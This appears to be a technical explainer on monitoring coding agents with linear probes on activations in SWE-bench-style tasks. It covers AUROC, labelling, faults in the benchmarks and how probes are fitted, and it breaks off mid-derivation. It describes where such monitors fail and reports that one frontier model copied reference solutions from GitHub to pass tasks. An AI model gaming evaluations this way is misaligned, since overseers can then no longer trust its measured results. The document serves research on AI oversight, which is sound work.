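# Monitoring coding agents with linear probes on SWE-bench-style tasks, and the failures such probes miss

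## What a probe monitor is and what it reads

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a neural network to estimate something, such as whether the code the network has just written is correct. Researchers have recently begun to apply such probes to coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until they submit a change or reach a limit. They hope to build a monitor that warns, while the agent is still working, that the code is wrong or that the attempt will fail. Most of the experiments use SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real open-source projects, or similar benchmarks.

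Monitoring an agent during an attempt is useful largely because attempts are expensive. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) recorded more than 22,000 attempts by coding agents, and the median attempt took 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Without a monitor, the operator learns whether the result works only at the end. With a good early warning, the operator could stop the attempt, ask a person for help or change the agent's strategy, which are the uses intended in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026).

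### From a GitHub issue to a graded patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from GitHub pull requests, which are code changes that developers propose to a project. They collected about 90,000 from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the new tests with and without the developers' fix, and threw out any pull request where no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

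For each task, the agent gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file specifying which lines to change. The grading program applies the patch and runs the fail-to-pass tests, plus other tests (a median of 51) that check whether the old functions still work. The patch counts only if every test passes.

One task, psf__requests-2317, comes from requests, a Python library for sending web requests. The issue reports that a line in sessions.py converts the method b'GET', a byte string, into the literal text "b'GET'", including the stray b and quotation marks. The library then sends a request with a method that does not exist and gets a 404 error. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) prints the complete record of a ten-step attempt at this task by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The agent searched for sessions.py, found two copies and opened the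 one that was not left over from the build process. It searched that file for the faulty function and jumped to line 428. At step five it edited the line to decode bytes into ordinary text first. It then created a test script, filled it in, ran it, got the status code 200 (success), deleted the script and submitted.

The patch passed the tests that decided the outcome, which the agent never saw. The agent had written code that behaves identically to an existing helper function in the library, which the developers' own fix called, but the tests do not measure duplication. The agent had only its own script to check the patch, and it ran the script only after the edit, so it had no failing result to compare with the 200.

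A run is one attempt like this, by one agent at one task, from the first prompt to the end. Many papers call it a "trajectory". A step is one response from the model together with the tool output that follows it. The prefix is the part of the run that exists when a monitor must decide. In the requests run, a monitor that decides after step five can use the search, the file contents and the edit, but not the script and its 200, which come later.

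The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the prompt and tools and executes the commands. SWE-agent, the scaffold in this example, shows files 100 lines at a time, rejects edits that contain certain syntax errors and shrinks all but the five latest tool outputs to one line each. Such details change results substantially. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18.0% with SWE-agent and 11.0% with an ordinary Linux shell. They also affect what a probe reads, because the scaffold determines the text from which the model computes its internal numbers. Silva and colleagues used mini-swe-agent, a minimal descendant of SWE-agent. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) also used it, with a limit of 100 steps. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) stopped their agents at 50 steps in *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder benchmark of the same form. A run can therefore end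 before the agent submits anything, and an empty patch fails.

### Activations and the weighted sum

Current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. For each token, the model carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back. Because information passes between layers through this list, researchers usually look there for what a model represents internally. A probe takes as input the list's values at one token and one layer, which are called activations. Silva and colleagues studied two models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which the list has 2,048 numbers, and sampled it at five depths between layer 1 and layer 40.

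Silva and colleagues point out that the list mixes whatever it encodes about the program with information about the task and the conversation so far. A probe has to isolate one kind of information from this mixture, and it may pick up the wrong kind.

The probe itself is simple arithmetic. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

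p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. Suppose that the residual stream had three numbers, and that a probe for "this run will fail" had the weights 0.8, 0.5 and −1.2 and the constant 0.1. At some step the activations are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65. A few steps later the activations are 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5. The sum has risen to 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.8, and the probe's output to about 0.94. (A sum of zero gives exactly 0.5.)

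A fitting procedure, usually logistic regression, finds the weights that best separate labelled examples, in this case activations from failed and successful runs. This doesn't change the language model. The 0.94 is an accurate probability only if about 94 out of 100 such runs fail, which has to be checked against outcomes.

Probes use a weak classifier because a weighted sum can do very little computation of its own. If it separates good code from bad, the distinction was probably already present in the activations in a form that is easy to extract. This does not show that the model uses the distinction. Silva and colleagues show that their probes can decode properties of the program, but they do not claim that the agent acts on that information.

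### Counting pairs and setting a threshold

Take five invented runs, each with a failure score from a probe.

| Run | Outcome | Failure score |
|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 0.9 |
| B | failed | 0.6 |
| C | failed | 0.3 |
| D | succeeded | 0.5 |
| E | succeeded | 0.2 |

The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC). It equals the fraction of pairs, each made of one failed run and one successful run, in which the failed run has the higher score, with a tie counting as half a pair. The three failed runs and two successful runs here make 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. A and B both score higher than D and E, while C scores higher than E but lower than D. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

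For a given set of runs, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would not change it. It also depends on which runs are paired. If A, B and C came from a hard task and D and E from an easy one, a score that reflected only task difficulty could have a high AUROC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues set out to measure this problem.

An operator acts on the scores by choosing an alarm threshold and flagging every run that scores at or above it. Recall is the share of failing runs that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of successful runs that it flags.

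| Threshold | Runs flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | A, B | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.40 | A, B, D | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.25 | A, B, C, D | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.40 flags a good run without catching another failure. Any threshold low enough to catch C also flags D, because D has the higher score.

A monitor that checks a run repeatedly has more chances to raise a false alarm. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, give the arithmetic for two checks that each let 98% of successful runs through. If both checks stop the same runs, 98% survive; if they stop different ones, only 96% do. The false-positive rate that matters to an operator is therefore the one for the whole run. (Ruan and colleagues use "recall" for the share of successful runs that survive every check, which is one minus the false-positive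 rate as defined here. It is easy to misread their results on this account.)

### Why read activations at all

Another way to monitor an agent is to have a second language model read and judge its output. This works on any agent, but the second model has to process all that text. A probe instead reads activations that the agent's model already computes to write its next token. With 2,048 activations, a probe adds about 2,048 multiplications per reading, which is negligible for a model of this size. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probing began as a diagnostic technique and was later proposed for monitoring because it takes little compute.

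Ruan and colleagues' monitor needs only one vector per turn and no second model. However, the documented way to extract that vector during operation in vLLM, the serving software, writes activations to shared storage and requires the operator to turn off chunked prefill. They did not measure how this affects speed or cost.

Activations may contain information that the agent's text leaves out. Ruan and colleagues tested this on agents in a text-based crafting game and a simulated web shop, using small models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They compared probes with a monitor that used only outward signs, such as the length of the response, the probability the model assigned to its own tokens, and error words in earlier feedback. In the first round, that monitor was barely better than chance, while on the crafting game the probes already reached an AUROC of 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another.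 But in the web shop, one model's probe started at 0.59 and another's stayed near chance for two rounds, so the early signal does not appear in every setting. The comparison monitor was also deliberately lightweight, so these results do not show that a probe would beat a strong language model reading the whole record.

Evidence from code is more modest. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, start from the observation that a model's output probabilities do not always track whether its code is correct, so an internal signal could do better. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), a probe tested on unfamiliar types of weakness scored a vulnerable function higher than its repaired version in 61 to 67% of pairs. The probe clearly beat simple prompting, but its advantage over the best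 prompting method, which has the model reason step by step first, was narrow and not always statistically significant. The activations therefore contain some useful information, but good prompting can recover much of it.

A probe needs the model's activations, but a customer using a model through an ordinary API gets only text and perhaps token probabilities. Yang and colleagues could print the full text of the GPT-4 Turbo run, but no outside reader could fit a probe to it. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can feed a saved run back through the model and collect the activations afterwards, as Ruan and colleagues did. The developer of a closed model can do the same in-house. Because outside researchers need access to the weights, the published work on coding agents relies on a few open-weight models, and Silva and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown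 that their results extend to frontier models.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Silva and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the code is correct at a given point in an agent's run. To label the training data, they saved the program after each edit and ran the benchmark's tests on every saved version. Their probes for full correctness reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and up to 0.73 with Laguna-XS.2. Earlier studies, such as one by Ribeiro and colleagues and *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* by Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), probed single pieces of generated code, mostly short functions that the model wrote in one go. Silva and colleagues applied the method to whole agent runs, in which the code changes with each edit and the model has seen only part of it.

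*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes a probe that reads the last token of a tool call, the text with which a model invokes a command, to detect whether the call is wrong. A scaffold could still hold the call back at that point. But a wrong call may matter little to the run as a whole. In another record that Yang and colleagues print, the agent searched a project for "--notes" and got an error because the search tool parsed the text as an option. The agent repeated the search and got the same error, then dropped the dashes, found the right file and went on to pass the tests.

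A monitor that predicts whether a run will fail has to do so from a prefix of the run, with the final verdict as its label. *ANTE* (2026) separates this prediction from the outcome of the next command. At every step, the agent writes one forecast of whether the command will exit without error and another of whether the hidden tests will pass in the end. These forecasts involve no probe, but the instructions tell the agent not to treat an unfinished task as a reason to predict failure, and that warning applies to probes too.

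The answers differ in the requests run. The code was wrong for the first four steps because the agent had not yet edited it. It was correct from step five, when the agent made the only edit in the patch that later passed. Because the run succeeded, an ideal failure monitor would have raised no alarm at any step. Every SWE-bench task starts from code that fails at least one of the tests, so an operator who used a perfect probe for current correctness as a failure alarm would stop every run before its first edit.

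## Choosing the tasks and the labels

A probe can learn only the distinction that its labels mark, so the labels determine what the monitor's score can measure. The choice of tasks matters almost as much, because most labels come from the tests included with the tasks.

### The benchmarks and their tests

SWE-bench Verified is a screened subset of 500 Python tasks from the original benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks in 2024. They looked for tests that were too specific, issue texts that were too vague and tests that failed only because of the machine's setup. Many of the 500 remaining tasks are small, and Deng and colleagues count 161 that need a change of only one or two lines.

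SWE-bench Pro leaves out small fixes. The average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. Of the benchmark's 1,865 tasks, the 731 public ones cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The rest are private, including 276 from startups' code. The issue text often leaves details open, so the agent also receives a written list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the classes and functions that the tests call.

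Both benchmarks grade a patch as the original SWE-bench does, with fail-to-pass tests and with pass-to-pass tests, which check existing functionality. A patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks one existing function fails, just as an empty patch does.

Larger collections exist, mostly for training agents. In *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) published 207,489 runs on about 20,000 pull requests in nine languages, drawn from the more than 32,000 tasks in SWE-rebench V2. They wanted clean examples for agents to imitate, so they removed every run that had an empty patch or reached the step limit, even if the patch worked. A failure monitor should catch many of those runs, but a probe fitted to this collection would have no examples of them.

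Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed two other large collections, with 80,036 and 67,074 runs, but used neither for their probes. The probes required the model's weights and the exact tokens it had processed, so they used the runs that Silva and colleagues had recorded on the 500 Verified tasks.

### Four kinds of label

The simplest way to label a run is to grade its final patch and give every step that result. This matches what an operator wants to know, but if an agent makes its fatal mistake at step 40, step 3 is still labeled "failed" even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The label also groups agents that submitted a wrong patch with agents that ran out of steps, and these may need different responses.

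Silva and colleagues instead labelled each saved version of the program in four respects: whether the code parses or compiles, whether it passes all the tests, whether fewer tests fail than at the start, and whether any test that used to pass now fails. Each label applies until the next edit. Here is how the last three labels work on an invented task with three fail-to-pass tests and 50 pass-to-pass tests.

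| Program version | Repaired tests | Broken tests | Fully correct | Partly correct | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 50 | no | no | no |
| After edit 1 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 50 | no | yes | yes |
| After edit 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 50 | no | yes | yes |
| After edit 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 50 | yes | yes | no |

If the agent submits after edit 3, the outcome label is "passed" for the whole run, including the steps where the program had a regression. The state labels show when the regression appears and disappears.

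Grading each edit requires more test runs than grading only the final result. Silva and colleagues had 22,714 runs but 79,480 edits to grade, about 3.5 times as many. The labels also don't measure whether the agent has found the cause of a bug, and they often hardly change during a run. The median run by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Verified contained a single edit, and only 2,161 of its 4,998 runs contained two or more. Some labels are also too imbalanced to be very useful for training a probe. On Verified, more than 92% of the labels for "parses or compiles" were positive, compared with 52 to 57% on Pro.

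Labeling the effect of the next command takes almost no extra work, since the scaffold receives the command's result anyway. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* uses a related label, marking each tool call as correct or incorrect. Such labels are plentiful and available immediately, but they are only loosely connected to the outcome of the run. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) examined 500 runs on SWE-smith, another set of coding tasks. The editing tool returned errors at a rate of 0.31 in failed runs and 0.12 in successful ones, so agents that succeed make these errors too. An edit can also apply cleanly and still be wrong. Sometimes an error is even desirable, since a script written to reproduce a bug should crash before the fix.

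When neither a test nor an exit code measures a behavior, such as ignoring an instruction, a person or a language model has to read the run and judge it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge failed runs of four agent setups. The model read the run, the patch, the grading log and the tests, then decided whether the agent's model or the task was at fault. This takes a lot of compute because the judge must process the whole record, and the judge also makes mistakes. Engineers checked all 200 tasks that this audit and a companion audit had flagged, and rejected the flags on 45.

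Judged labels also depend on which model does the judging and how the prompt is worded. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked two models whether a task's tests require something that the task description leaves open. GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged tasks known to be fine 18% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4% of the time. On the tasks used to develop the prompt, replacing the detailed instructions with one paragraph reduced the share of faulty tasks that both models caught from 81% to 72%. The models judged tasks rather than runs, so the error rates for judging behaviour may be quite different.

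People don't settle every case either. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes patches that passed their tests but two language models judged wrong, with a counterexample confirming each verdict. When two of the paper's authors checked 15 of these without seeing the verdicts, one called 10 incorrect and the other 12. Anyone who fits a probe to judged labels should first have a sample checked this way, because fitting treats the judge's errors as correct labels.

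For an alarm that stops failing runs, the final outcome is still the natural label, since it records the event the operator wants to avoid. State labels are more useful for finding where a run went wrong. The quality of the benchmark's tests limits the accuracy of both kinds of label.

### When the tests are wrong

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose tasks that models often failed. If every other task were sound, the 82 would still make up about 16% of Verified.

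The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforces one particular implementation. The tests for pylint-dev__pylint-4551, for example, import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. An agent can solve the reported problem and still fail because it chose another name. Another 18.8% of tasks had tests for behaviour missing from the task description. The tests for sympy__sympy-18199 cover three separate issues, but the agent is given only one.

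OpenAI also found that models remember some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a required parameter that it knew from a later release of the software. A model may pass such a task because it recognises the problem, and a probe trained on that "passed" label could learn to detect recognition instead of good work.

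OpenAI first recommended Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents reviewed these, with a human making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken. Engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. OpenAI summarised the results as about 30% of the benchmark. Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks in the same depth, so more faults may remain.

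Others have since checked the same 731 tasks by different standards. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts tasks that an agent cannot solve from the information it gets. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the quality of the tests from 0 to 100 and kept the tasks whose tests scored above 80. Aggarwal and Hu counted tasks that both their judges considered too strict, and Dan and colleagues counted every task they repaired or removed.

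| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | What it counts | Share of 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | unsolvable tasks | 15–24% |
| OpenAI, agents with human review | broken tasks | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | broken tasks | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | tests stricter than the description | 35% |
| *SWEPatchTest* | tests below the quality threshold | 37% |
| Dan and colleagues | tasks repaired or removed | 66% |

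The last figure is not an estimate of wrong labels, because for 223 of the 480 tasks behind it, Dan and colleagues changed only grading files, for example to stop a script from running the whole repository's tests. Some of the defects in those files did produce false verdicts. The grader could run out of memory, or start so many parallel processes that it crashed and reported that no tests had run. Fitting a probe to the resulting labels would mean training it to find signs of failure in runs where the agent had done nothing wrong.

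Faulty tests can also let bad patches through. In one task, the tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, so a function that always returned "false" passed. Agents can exploit the setup as well. Before Dan and colleagues blocked network access, one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them.

To find out how many failures are false, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the excessive requirements in the tests for Verified tasks that their judges had flagged. They then ran the loosened tests on 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Some of these may be wrong patches that the looser tests no longer catch. When they made the model loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of comparable patches passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless many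 of the original failures were false.

These errors are more common on the hardest tasks. The judges flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 agents had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of those agents had solved. "Failed" labels are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, and they become less reliable as agents improve, because the genuine failures disappear first.

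Label errors can lower the measured score of even a perfect probe. Suppose 30% of the runs labelled "failed" actually contain a correct patch, and all the "passed" labels are right. A perfect detector of correct code separates the other 70%, which are true failures, from every success. It cannot tell the mislabelled 30% from successes, so it gets half of those pairs right, and its measured AUROC is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how much label errors could have affected their own results by corrupting known fractions of the labels and refitting their predictor. They concluded that the mislabelling they observed was too small to hide an AUROC near 0.60 between runs of the same task, but could hide a weaker effect.

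Cleaner task sets can leave too few failed attempts to fit or test a failure probe. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept, leaving about four failures. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that outside researchers could probe, solved 97.5%, leaving about 16. Researchers who want reliable labels therefore also need harder tasks or weaker agents.

### Why one run per task is not enough

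If an agent attempts each task only once, a "failed" label could mean that the task was too hard for the agent or that this attempt went badly. To separate the two, researchers need tasks that the same agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

Suppose that an agent solves a task with probability q, and makes r independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability q^r, and all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^r. The chance of seeing both outcomes is what remains, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write it:

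P(both outcomes) = 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r.

For q = 0.9 and r = 10, the chance of ten successes is 0.9^10, or about 0.349, and the chance of ten failures is negligible, so the chance of getting at least one of each is about 0.651. For q = 0.5, ten successes and ten failures each have a probability of 1/1,024, so the chance of getting at least one of each is about 0.998.

| Attempts | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 |
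|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.998 |

Even with ten attempts per task, about a third of the tasks that an agent solves 90% of the time will show no failure. The rest provide few comparisons between a success and a failure. For example, nine successes and one failure make nine pairs, while five of each make 25.

Silva and colleagues aimed for ten runs per task and sampled the models' output with some randomness so that the runs would differ. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that 203 of the 500 Verified tasks (40.6%) had both successful and failed runs with Laguna-XS.2, and 174 (34.8%) did with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Both percentages are well below the 65% expected if every task had a success rate of q = 0.9, so many tasks must have success rates even closer to 0 or 1. Even with about 5,000 runs per model, only the tasks with both outcomes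 allow a comparison between a successful run and a failed one.

Choosing tasks by how often a model has passed them can improve this yield. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* provides 1,087 training tasks with a count of how often a base model passed each. The model never passed 138 of them, always passed 379 and sometimes passed 570. These counts apply only to that model, and a stronger agent might solve many of the 570 every time.

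Repeated runs also reduce the damage from faulty tests. If a test rejects every correct patch, all ten runs fail and the task drops out of comparisons between its runs. But if the agent happens to name its function get_annotation in three of the ten runs of the pylint task, that task has both outcomes and stays in the comparison, and its labels separate the runs that guessed the name from those that did not.

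## Recording activations and fitting the probe

Researchers can collect activations from a saved run because, in the models discussed here, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Feeding the saved run back through the model once therefore gives the same vectors the model computed during the run, apart from rounding, but only if the tokens are exactly the same.

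An ordinary chat log may not preserve the exact tokens that the model read and wrote. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on training an agent model, describes three causes. Converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens. The chat template, which wraps each message in markers for its role, can render an old message differently. The scaffold can also leave internal content out of the log. The report's solution is to place a proxy between the scaffold and the model that records the ID of every token going in or out.

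In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026), re-encoding changed the tokens in at most 8 of 2,048 answers from Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic and school maths problems, but in 4 to 5% of the maths answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. Re-applying a chat template altered the text itself in four of six constructed test cases, and writing out a tool call again altered it in all nine. Those cases are too few to give a rate, but a coding agent makes dozens of tool calls per run, so the template and the tool calls are probably a bigger risk than re-encoding.

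Silva and colleagues' collection contains the exact token IDs, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed directly. They also measured how often the model's next-token prediction matched the recorded token, since a badly loaded model would match far less often. To save memory, they excluded runs above 16,000 tokens. They did this rather than truncating them because truncation would have made the visible part depend on the run's final length, which is unavailable to a live monitor. For Laguna-XS.2, 142 of the 203 tasks with both outcomes remained.

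### Choosing positions and layers

A run has tens of thousands of tokens and the model has dozens of layers, so researchers store only a sample of the activations. Silva and colleagues recorded activations at every fifth token the agent generated, at layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40, because they wanted to follow the program throughout the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues wanted a forecast at fixed moments, so they used the last token of the agent's response after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. The last token is a natural choice because its activations can depend on all the tokens before it.

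Silva and colleagues collected 22.4 million vectors, which would fill about 92 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The effective sample is smaller than that count suggests, because neighbouring vectors share almost all their context and usually their label, and all the vectors come from 1,231 tasks. They also compute AUROC over token positions rather than runs, so a run in which the agent wrote 10,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one with 1,000.

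### Splitting and fitting

Before fitting the probe, the researcher sets some tasks aside for testing. All runs of a task have to go to the same side of the split. If eight of a task's ten runs were in the training set and two in the test set, the probe could learn to recognise the task and repeat its usual label. Activations make this easy. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used them to identify the repository the agent was working in, with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Like Silva and colleagues, they split by task, but different tasks from one repository can still fall on both sides of such a split.

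Logistic regression then looks for the weights w and the constant b that make this quantity as small as possible:

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The sum runs over n training examples. The label yᵢ is 1 or 0 (here, 1 for a correct program), and pᵢ is the probe's output for example i, from the earlier formula. A correct program has a loss of 0.11 if the probe outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength λ.

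A simpler method skips the search and sets the weights to the mean activation of the correct programs (μ₁) minus that of the incorrect ones (μ₀): w = μ₁ − μ₀.

The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a model has only two activations. Both grow with the length of the run so far, but the first is also higher by 2 if the program is correct.

| Activations | Program | Score with w = (2, 0) | Score with w = (1, −1) |
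|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | correct | 4 | 2 |
| (6, 4) | correct | 12 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | incorrect | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | incorrect | 8 | 0 |

The correct programs have mean (4, 2) and the incorrect ones (2, 2), so the probe's weights, the difference of means, are (2, 0). With these weights, the incorrect program at (4, 4) scores higher than the correct one at (2, 0) only because its run is longer. The correct program scores higher in the other three of the four correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

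Logistic regression starts the same way. If all weights are zero, every p is 0.5, and the first adjustment moves w along (2, 0). But with w = (0.5, 0), the incorrect program at (4, 4) gets a p of 0.88. The next adjustment mostly corrects this mistake and makes the second weight negative. The weights eventually settle in the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the length and puts all four pairs in order.

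Without the penalty, the weights in this example would grow without limit, since larger weights always push p closer to 0 or 1. With equally many correct and incorrect examples, a very strong penalty forces the solution back to the difference-of-means direction. λ therefore controls how much the probe can correct for other things mixed into the activations. More correction can improve the probe or make it fit accidents of the training tasks.

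*Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?* (2025) uses a method related to the difference of means. It contrasts activations for correct and incorrect code written for the same task, which keeps differences between tasks out of the direction. However, pairing does not remove variation unrelated to correctness from a single program's score. In the table above, subtracting each incorrect program from the correct one of the same length gives (2, 0) again, with the same error as before.

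Researchers choose λ and the other settings on tasks held out from both fitting and the final test. Silva and colleagues tried 20 random combinations of learning rate, penalty, batch size and stopping rule for every probe at every layer, and kept the one with the best validation AUROC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split each training portion again by task and used that inner split to choose the penalty. The layer should also be chosen on held-out tasks. Silva and colleagues' headline numbers are the best of five layers, which slightly overstates performance, but neighbouring layers score so similarly that this makes little difference.

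### What a shuffled-label control rules out

With 2,048 weights, a probe can usually separate 2,000 examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore often check the procedure by shuffling the training labels and running all of it again. If the probe still scores above 0.5 on the test tasks, the procedure has a flaw, such as test examples leaking into the training set. Silva and colleagues' probes scored between 0.500 and 0.507 when trained on shuffled labels.

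The shuffled-label control rules out the possibility that the fitting procedure alone produced the score, but it does not show which property of the run the probe detects. If failed runs are longer and the probe measures only length, shuffling also breaks the link between length and label, so the control score falls to 0.5, as it would for a probe that measured correctness.

Rival signals of this kind are easy to find. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted a run's length from the activations almost exactly (R² up to 0.98, where 1 is perfect). *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem before it writes any tokens, mostly with an AUROC above 0.7. That signal is real, so a control with shuffled labels would not rule it out, but it cannot be a judgement of the answer because no answer exists yet.

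To rule out a particular rival explanation, a researcher has to test for it specifically. *Goal-Drift Probes* does this for the step number, with a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. The probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. After removal of all the information about the step number that a linear formula could extract, the AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer. In the two-number example above, removing the length in this way would leave +1 for both correct programs and −1 for both incorrect ones, so even the difference of means would separate them.

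Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also checked that their procedure could detect a signal known to be present. They gave it a feature that encoded the outcome, and it scored 1.000, so a broken probe would not explain a weak result on real activations.

### Reading the current program

Silva and colleagues ran their two models in mini-swe-agent, with at most 100 steps per run and 180 seconds per command. They collected 9,989 runs on Verified and 12,725 on Pro. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Poolside says its Laguna-XS.2 has 33 billion parameters, with 3 billion active, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is about as large.

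They fitted a separate probe for each of the four program properties described earlier. These are the AUROCs at the best layer.

| Property | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Verified | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Fully correct | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Partly correct | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
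| Regression | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Probes for full correctness score about 0.10 higher on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on both benchmarks. Each model's score is nearly the same on Verified and Pro, although Pro's tasks are larger and cover more languages. The choice of layer affects the score more than the choice of benchmark. The probes are weakest at layer 1, best at layers 21 and 31, and somewhat weaker at the last layer.

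| Full correctness | Layer 1 | Layer 11 | Layer 21 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Laguna-XS.2, Pro | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Verified | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Pro | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Silva and colleagues suggest that the last layers give up abstract information in favour of what the model needs to choose its next token.

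The parsing probe does not follow this pattern. On Pro it already reaches 0.76 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.73 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at layer 1, and deeper layers add almost nothing. A model has done very little processing after one layer, so it is unlikely to have checked whether a whole project compiles. The probe may instead be detecting the programming language, which would be enough to score well if projects in some of Pro's four languages fail to compile more often. This is a guess, because Silva and colleagues do not report scores for each language.

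The same probe barely beats chance on Verified, where nearly all positions are labeled "parses". Silva and colleagues attribute this to the label imbalance. AUROC does not depend on how common each label is, but the imbalance leaves the probe with fewer examples of broken code to learn from.

### The stretch before the first edit

Silva and colleagues treat the original program as an edit made before the run begins. Because that program always fails its target tests, they label every token up to the agent's first real edit "incorrect". A detector that picks up only whether the agent has edited the code yet will therefore beat chance at predicting correctness, even though it has no information about the quality of the edit.

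How well it does follows from the definition of AUROC. Let q be the share of incorrect positions that come before the first edit. Pair a random correct position, which always comes after an edit, with a random incorrect one. With probability q the incorrect one comes from before the edit, and the detector orders the pair properly. Otherwise both positions come after an edit and the detector gives a tie, which counts as half. So

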